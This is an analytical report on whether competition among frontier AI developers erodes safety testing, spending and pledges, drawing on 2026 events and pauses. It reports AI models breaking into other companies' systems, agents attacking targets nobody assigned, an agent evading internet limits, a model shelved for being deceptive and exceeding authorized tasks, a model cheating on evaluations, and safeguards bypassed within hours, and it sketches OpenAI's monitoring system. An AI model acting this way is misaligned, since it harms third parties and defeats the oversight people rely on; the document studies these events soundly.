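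Outside testers complained of the same problem in 2026. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some of them were getting days instead of weeks to test a model. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on its use prevented large evaluations. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, attributed these limits to companies giving access voluntarily and said testers "have to stay on their good side".

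Neither Axios nor the testers it quotes say how many days each developer allowed for testing each model, so nobody can compare the cuts with rivals' launches. METR had already said in 2025 that it evaluated o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple tools. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may also be reluctant to complain, so public statements may understate the problem.

Short tests can still find serious faults. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards against hacking "within hours". OpenAI said it had fixed them before the public release. METR found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had assessed. But OpenAI had the last two weeks before the release because the American government had asked it to limit access, so those weeks don't show how long the company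 would have tested by choice.

David Robinson, the most senior witness to the pace of releases, spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. After resigning in 2026, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's inside view of many launches makes him a better witness than an outsider, but in the remarks quoted he does not connect any shortened test to a rival's launch.

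### Late and missing safety documents

A developer in a hurry can also release a model first and publish its safety document later. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card 87 days after the launch. In 2025, Google took about three weeks to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it first labelled experimental. xAI took six weeks for Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

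By 2026, California law required large developers to publish transparency reports with new frontier models. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken that law by releasing Grok 4.5 without such a report. Grok 4.5 came out the same week as GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the Center for AI Safety judged it to be months behind the best models.

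This looks like the laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe, which cuts corners because it is behind, but it is only one company, and its record of late documents may not be a response to its rivals. OpenAI and Google were at or near the front when they published late, so the delays have no obvious link to position in the race. A developer may also have finished its tests on time and only written them up late.

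Some safety reports have grown longer. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card from three months earlier. Anthropic was reporting far more about its tests while releasing models quickly, which a simple decline in care would not easily explain. But a longer card doesn't necessarily mean more thorough testing, because a developer can fill pages with the results of quick automated tests.

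### Shorter tests without a race

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can shorten testing even at a company with no competitors.

Developers also release smaller improvements more often. OpenAI's six launches in the second half of 2026 came about 23 days apart. At that rate, if it had tested each model for six months, it would have had about eight in testing at once. If it had tested each for three weeks, it would have been testing a model for 18 of every 20 weeks. Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases* describes developers competing to offer the right model at the right price for a particular kind of work. Many of these models are cheaper versions of one the developer has already tested. A developer can reasonably spend less time testing a small change, but several small changes can add up to a large one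 that nobody has examined as a whole.

It is also hard to say how large a step a new model is. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, but on one test of exploiting software flaws, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Someone judging by the general score would have thought Astra needed only a light check. OpenAI waited for new safety measures, which suggests it went by the model's dangerous abilities instead.

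Some developers also believe they learn more from real use than from longer tests. Robinson says OpenAI relies heavily on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a model and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He thinks this is too dangerous for advanced systems. A company could hold this belief without fearing a rival, but the belief also suits a company that wants to launch quickly, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it is sincere.

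Some want developers to test models earlier. Shortly after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organization Apollo Research, wrote in an X post reported by Axios that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. If developers tested during training, the time between finishing a model and launching it could shrink even as total testing grew.

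To separate these explanations from rivalry, a researcher would need the start and end dates of each model's tests, the staff and computing power used, and the originally planned launch date. Automation should shorten tests steadily, even when no rival launch is near. Rivalry should shorten them most when a competitor is about to launch, even for models with large new abilities. If tests are shorter because each model improves less on the last, a model with a large jump in dangerous abilities should get a longer test regardless of what rivals are doing.

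The time outside testers get with a model is a particularly useful measure, because a developer's own automation does not speed up their work. If a company cuts that time from three weeks to four days, efficiency is a poor explanation, though the company might also be short of computing power or worried about leaks. The most informative comparison would therefore be between two similar models from the same developer, one launched just after a rival's and the other when there were fewer rival launches.

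## Do developers spend less on safety as competition tightens?

A developer could halve the time it spends testing before a launch and still do more for safety overall, for example by hiring people to study how its AI systems reason. A broader measure is the safety share, the fraction of a developer's staff, money, computing power or published papers that goes to safety. Race models predict that a leading developer's safety share will fall as its rivals get closer. Developers disclose too little for anyone to test this directly, so much of the evidence comes from promises they made and later changed or dropped.

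### A rising budget and a falling share

Suppose a company's computing power grows fourfold in a year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Safety research | 100 | 200 |
| Safety share | 10% | 5% |
| Training the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 100 | 800 |
| Safety share if this training counts | 20% | 25% |

The company has doubled its safety research, but safety's share of the total has halved because everything else grew faster. If the company also counts as safety work the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, the share goes up instead.

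That training makes a model safer and also easier to sell. In a race model, safety effort means resources that could have gone into speed, so a count of safety effort should leave out anything the company would have done for commercial reasons anyway. Outsiders can't tell which work that is, and people inside the company may not agree on it either.

The trend in safety spending can also depend on whether it is measured as a share of staff or of computing power. Monitoring takes many chips and few people, while studying a model's inner workings may take the opposite mix. A company that moved from studying inner workings to monitoring could report that safety's share of staff fell while its share of computing power rose.

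A fall in the share of spending that goes to safety isn't always dangerous. Writing a test for knowledge of biological weapons costs about the same for a small company as for a large one, so it takes up a smaller share of spending as a company grows. But the cost of monitoring grows with the amount of work a model does, so a company that let monitoring's share fall would leave more of that work unmonitored.

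### What the companies disclose

Filings for public offerings are a promising source, because companies face penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests, but that duty sets no minimum for safety spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, against commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. Cash is therefore unlikely to limit its safety work now, and the share of computing power it gives to safety would be better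 evidence of its priorities than the share of dollars.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). This doesn't show what share of OpenAI's total computing power goes to safety, because the company did not say how much of that total it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out. Monitoring would use 2% of the total if the monitored work took up a tenth of it, and 10% if it took up half.

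Data on the number of safety staff are even scarcer. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked nine developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Even that number is for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

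OpenAI did mention money in its answers. Its non-profit foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", and promised in March 2026 to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI did not say how much of this money would go to making its own models safe.

Published papers are easy to count. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that only about 2% of the world's AI research was about safety, but this includes universities as well as companies. For a single developer, the share of papers about safety can mislead. Google became less willing to publish its research after ChatGPT was released. If a company withholds its capabilities research but keeps publishing its safety research, the safety share of its papers will rise even if the work its researchers do hasn't changed.

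### Grades instead of budgets

The AI Safety Index is meant to assess companies' overall conduct. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had received a C+ in the winter, but its new score is 0.02 short of that grade, so the change doesn't indicate a sharp decline.

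The three companies at the front of the race also got the best grades. This fits Stafford and colleagues' model, in which laggards cut corners, better than the idea that leaders neglect safety most. But the reviewers relied heavily on what companies publish, and large companies have more people to write policies. None of the three companies that failed had answered the survey, so the reviewers may have marked them down partly for not responding.

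Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long called for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own controls. Both points are reasons not to treat a grade as a measure of spending, though neither explains the differences among the top three.

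### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. It assigned the work to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The wording left it unclear whether the team would get a fifth of that capacity every year or a fixed amount spread over the four years. Even if it got a fifth every year, its share of OpenAI's total computing power would have shrunk as the total grew. If the total had doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 20% to 2.5% by the fourth year.

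The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the amount it had promised. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, also reports that the team never received its full allocation.

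This is good evidence that OpenAI prioritized other uses of scarce chips over the safety work it had promised, but weak evidence that it did so because of rivals. OpenAI made the pledge seven months after launching ChatGPT, when Google and Microsoft were already hurrying, so competition didn't stop it from making the promise. Serving a fast-growing number of customers would also have strained its chip supply, even without a rival close behind.

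### More effort after an accident

In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI "shifted resources towards safety" while it paused some of its training, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which can alert staff. Staff are expected to stop the work if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also gave safety research priority in moving to its new, more secure computing environments, and that the company said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason.

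OpenAI did this under heavy competition. Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue and had said only days earlier that Anthropic's own safeguards were good enough to continue. A company that reduces its precautions whenever a rival is close should not have done this, so the episode counts against the first prediction.

It better fits the fifth prediction, that high perceived risk weakens racing. In July OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and on 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. But an ordinary firm would also have reacted, because the attack exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and lost customers, and monitoring also protects OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says the new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the break-in.

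OpenAI was also reorganizing its safety work at the time. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson denying this, but neither side disputes that separate senior people now lead the work on biological and cyber risks. Nobody seems to have lost their job. A count of safety team members might have shown a large cut even if a measure of computing power showed a large increase.

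### Permission to relax

Developers have also written down some of their likely reactions to rivals. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will look for and what safeguards each would require. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, found that thirteen organizations had published frameworks by October 2025. At least six of these frameworks compared the developer's risk with that of rivals' models.

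| Company | The comparison in its framework, October 2025 | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | It could adjust safeguards if a rival has a highly capable model without comparable ones | Must confirm the facts, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
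| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security levels if public models with similar abilities have weaker security | Few stated |
| Meta | A model is critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without it | Unclear how Meta applies this |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | Part of a wider assessment |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools | May not include rivals' models |

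Only the first three are clearly about relaxing safeguards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon include the comparison in their definition of danger, so a rival's release could mean that a model never needs the stricter safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses by arguing that one more risky model adds little when a rival's is already available. Williams and colleagues doubt this because a company can't easily check a rival's safeguards and some harms grow with the number of users. If a model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same independent risk nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, to 1.99%.

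OpenAI's clause would allow it to weaken its safeguards to match a rival's, but not to go below them. If every developer had that clause and obeyed it, none of them could start a downward spiral. But a single careless developer outside the group could still lead the rest to lower their safeguards toward its level.

The clauses spread quickly. Anthropic's 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the company widened it in October 2024. Google DeepMind added its version on 4 February 2025, 15 days after DeepSeek released R1, and OpenAI followed in April. This timing is weak evidence of panic about DeepSeek, because Anthropic widened its clause before R1 came out, and many developers had promised governments they would publish frameworks by the February summit in Paris.

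No developer appears to have invoked such a clause. Williams and colleagues mention no case, and OpenAI has promised to disclose it publicly if it invokes its own. The other companies have made no promise as clear, so one of them could have relaxed a safeguard without disclosing it.

### Anthropic's new policy

A developer can also rewrite its framework instead of invoking an exception. Anthropic did this when it dropped its 2023 commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, relies instead on published risk reports, outside reviews and a "roadmap" of safety goals. By April Anthropic had met two of those goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed targets.

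Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". One board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader takes full precautions only if its lead is large enough. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, and a promise that applies only to a clear leader may never bind anyone in a close race. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to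 competitors.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's researchers judged it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but they feared that others would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought the revision had already "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their competitor clauses about a year before Anthropic's revision, so they can't have copied those clauses from it.

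These changes support the first prediction only for written promises, which can differ from actual effort. In August 2026, OpenAI had a competitor clause and a close rival that saw no need to slow down, but it still spent more on safeguards.

### A race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this "Race to the Top" works. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a few job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. Once several do, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure, and rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic has published.

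This mechanism doesn't contradict race models. It changes the price of safety in them. Suppose that in Armstrong and colleagues' model a fraction k of the cost of safety comes back through better recruits and more customers. The leader's safety level then rises from D/e to

D/(e(1 − k)).

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 if it recovers none of what it gives up for safety (k is zero) and 0.4 if it recovers half. If it recovers everything, nobody has any reason to skimp on safety.

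The evidence that k is large comes mostly from Amodei's recollections of what rivals did after losing candidates, and he has an interest in that conclusion. The spread of safety frameworks is firmer evidence. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. But governments were also asking for frameworks, so Anthropic's example may not be the only reason they spread. Competitor clauses spread among the same companies too, so if developers copy Anthropic, they can also copy its exceptions.

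Amodei also concedes that the approach works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. With amounts and dates, outsiders could check whether these sacrifices were large and whether rivals then made similar ones. Public relations would be a better explanation if companies adopted only cheap practices, or dropped them when they became expensive.

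Recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, so a race to the top should improve visible practices most. The index partly supports this. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, and OpenAI got a B− and a D+. But preventing a catastrophe is also much harder than sharing information, and that alone could explain the gap. Almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, although such a review would be visible and would presumably impress recruits.

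### Who leaves

If talented people reward safety, they should leave companies that neglect it. OpenAI has lost many senior people who worked on safety and related questions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists Heidecke, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, the former head of mission alignment Joshua Achiam, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause in August. If Freedman is right, fear of losing staff helped make OpenAI more careful, much as Amodei's mechanism implies.

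A resignation is most informative when the person gives a specific reason and loses something by leaving. Leike's complaint about computing power meets the first condition, and it matches what others told Fortune. A list of names alone is much less informative. Four departures would be 10% of a staff of 40 but 1% of 400, and OpenAI did not give the institute a headcount. People also leave because of reorganizations, better offers or exhaustion, and journalists are more likely to report the exit of a safety researcher than that of an engineer who worked on speed.

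A lack of public criticism from employees doesn't prove that they are content either, since some may have signed agreements not to disparage the company. The institute's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing such an agreement against a former employee.

A departure also doesn't necessarily reduce the industry's safety effort. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic and continued the same kind of research there. Such a move lowers the share of OpenAI's effort that goes to safety and raises Anthropic's. In a race model, the effect on the danger depends on which company wins.

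## When a developer held back, did its rivals exploit it?

The third prediction is that when a developer slows down for safety, its rivals will use the chance to gain on it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, the rivals may hold back too if everyone sees enough danger. Developers have now slowed down often enough, mostly in 2026, to test the prediction.

Restraint here means a decision to delay, limit or stop training or release for safety reasons, without a binding agreement. Many delays don't qualify. In 2025 Meta delayed its largest Llama 4 model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, according to The Wall Street Journal, and the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek delayed its successor to R1 after having trouble training it on Huawei's chips. Launches that a company holds back at a government's request don't count either. The relevant facts in each remaining case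 are what the developer held back, for how long, whether rivals could see it, what the developer lost, and whether rivals sped up, held back too or did neither.

### Three early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large, and two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of computing. Neither project looks like an attempt to gain from OpenAI's caution, since language models earned almost nothing at the time.

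Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It explained this only when it launched Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Rivals hadn't known about the decision, so they couldn't exploit it. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that a rumour had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one, which became ChatGPT, within weeks. If the report is right, OpenAI hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic was putting off. Had Anthropic announced that it was holding Claude back, OpenAI might have felt less pressure to hurry, or it might have seen a chance to get ahead.

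In July 2025, by contrast, Altman immediately announced that OpenAI would delay its gpt-oss models, which it released about three and a half weeks later. Alibaba and Z.ai published strong open models in between, but such models take more than three weeks to train, so at most the two companies timed their launches in response to the delay.

### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

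In a plan for computer security that spring, OpenAI instead argued for giving trusted defenders wider access to AI tools, predicting that advanced hacking ability would soon spread beyond a few American companies. The disagreement was about how many people to trust, and wider access also suited OpenAI, which wanted to sell such tools. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and DeepSeek released V4 the same month, too soon for either to have built its model in response.

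### Two companies pause in the same summer

Later cases have affected training as well as release. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about who should decide to slow down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, while OpenAI argued that governments, not "private companies acting alone", should set the rules.

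In July OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during an internal test, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models had taken unauthorized actions. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The two companies endorsed the letter within hours, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

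OpenAI had already stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and a significant amount of work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI wrote that tightening security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. Fortune (2026) reported that work on products for customers continued.

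OpenAI gave the first customers access to Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after the slowdown became public. In *Path to Astra*, posted two days earlier, it had concluded that the model did have a critical level of hacking ability, the first of its models to get that rating, and had set out the safeguards needed for release. OpenAI never published the original launch date, so outsiders can't tell whether its caution delayed Astra by a month or not at all.

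On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work too. It had stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

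The summer of 2026 is the best evidence so far of two rivals holding back at the same time. Nobody could have seen this in mid-August, when Anthropic was saying that its safeguards were good enough to continue. But the companies weren't necessarily matching each other. Each paused after its own models had misbehaved, and Anthropic kept quiet about its pause until it was mostly over. A shared fright could have caused both pauses, just as shared technical progress can cause launches to coincide. The letter may also have contributed. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered on X whether the pauses were a success for the letter, and asked that companies act before an accident next time.

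### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI judged this less serious than July's incident, but paused training and testing of its latest models and stopped using them with tools internally. It announced the pause on 25 September and said it expected to "hit pause" again in future (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

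Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon dates the decision to pause to 25 September, which would make the pause only six days long. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so rivals who relied on public statements would have believed for three weeks that it was still paused. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had blocked the training environment from the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

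Customers noticed little of the pause, as ChatGPT ran as usual and OpenAI held its developer conference on 29 September, in the middle of it. The pause did set back research. OpenAI decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one with more safety training, so it lost that run's results as well as the days it spent paused.

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. According to the newspaper, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after OpenAI had planned to release a new model. Giving up a nearly finished model is a larger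 sacrifice than an 11-day pause. But a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product, so an ordinary software company might have shelved it too.

### Anthropic delays its next model

Of these training delays, only the one Anthropic decided on in November did not follow an accident. Over the summer, Amodei had come to support slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in OpenAI's July incident a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

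Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. In the essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Amodei also called for government-backed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and for coordination with authoritarian states.

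In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would give up nearly half its lead.

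Anthropic also promised that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step, and it is small. Suppose each new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the last. In 14 days at the old speed, they would do as much as in about 11.7 days at the new one, so each wait would delay progress by a little over two days.

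| Case | What stopped | How long | Could rivals see it? | Cost | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model | Nearly 9 months | Yes | Little | Neither sped up nor matched |
| Claude, 2022 | Release | Most of a year | No | A possible head start on ChatGPT | OpenAI sped up because of a rumour |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Release | 3½ weeks | Yes | Little | Neither |
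| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | About 2 months | Yes | Wider sales in that time | Neither |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Some training and work on Astra | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Partly, from August | "Great", but no figure | Anthropic also paused, after its own incidents |
| Anthropic, July–August 2026 | Some training and testing | Several weeks | Not until 1 September | Not disclosed | OpenAI also paused, after its own incident |
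| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its latest models | 11 days | Start after 5 days, end after 3 weeks | An abandoned training run | Neither, as far as launches show |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | 2½ to 7 weeks until the next model | Yes, through the press | A nearly finished model | Neither, as far as launches show |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | From 30 November | Nearly half of a three-month lead | Too early to tell |

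### Did rivals launch more while OpenAI was paused?

A rival's launches are easier to date than the rest of its behaviour. Between 9 July and 23 November, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers launched 18 of the main models listed earlier, or about one every eight days. At that rate, they would have launched three or four in the 27 days between the announcement of OpenAI's slowdown over Astra and the model's release. They launched at least three, all at the start of September: Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 came out sometime that month and may have been a fourth.

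The second pause is a better test, because rivals had reason to think it lasted from 25 September to 23 October. Again, three or four launches would have been normal. There were between one and five, but the exact count is uncertain because four of the possible launches have no exact date here. Even five would happen by chance about a third of the time.

Rivals didn't visibly rush out models while OpenAI was paused. This doesn't rule out exploitation, because a company that decided in August to take advantage of the pause would have put more chips into training, and the resulting model might not appear until winter. Rivals also had little reason to exploit an 11-day pause, since they could gain at most 11 days from it. They might behave very differently if a developer stopped for a year.

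There is little sign that customers moved either. Anthropic had already overtaken OpenAI in revenue by August, so OpenAI's pauses can't have caused that. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gave no figure, and it had a reason to stress the cost because it was arguing for shared rules that would stop cautious companies from falling behind.

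Evidence that developers matched each other's restraint is limited to two companies. In early September, Nolan described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause, after OpenAI. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the letter, but their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

### OpenAI's proposals of 30 November

OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day as Amodei's second essay, "mere hours" later according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. OpenAI had prepared the substance earlier, though it may have timed the release as a response to the essay. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, promised proposals on pacing "soon", and Pachocki had put forward one of the main ideas the week before.

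In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

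They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower scores are better. This would be a convenient measure for pretraining, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Both companies blamed the summer's incidents partly on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss the kind of danger that led them to pause.

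OpenAI's position had moved towards Anthropic's since June. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and wanted shared rules on when development should slow or stop. *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reports that Altman later backed independent auditors too, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Agreeing with a rival's argument is much easier than matching its delay, and OpenAI did not announce a six-week delay of its own on 30 November, though it had already lost time to its two earlier pauses.

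### Were the pauses genuine?

Sceptics suspect that the delays companies present as safety measures would have happened anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the announcement, and a reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and needed its chips for the later stages of training. That is plausible, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and a company short of computing power loses little by postponing a run it has no chips for.

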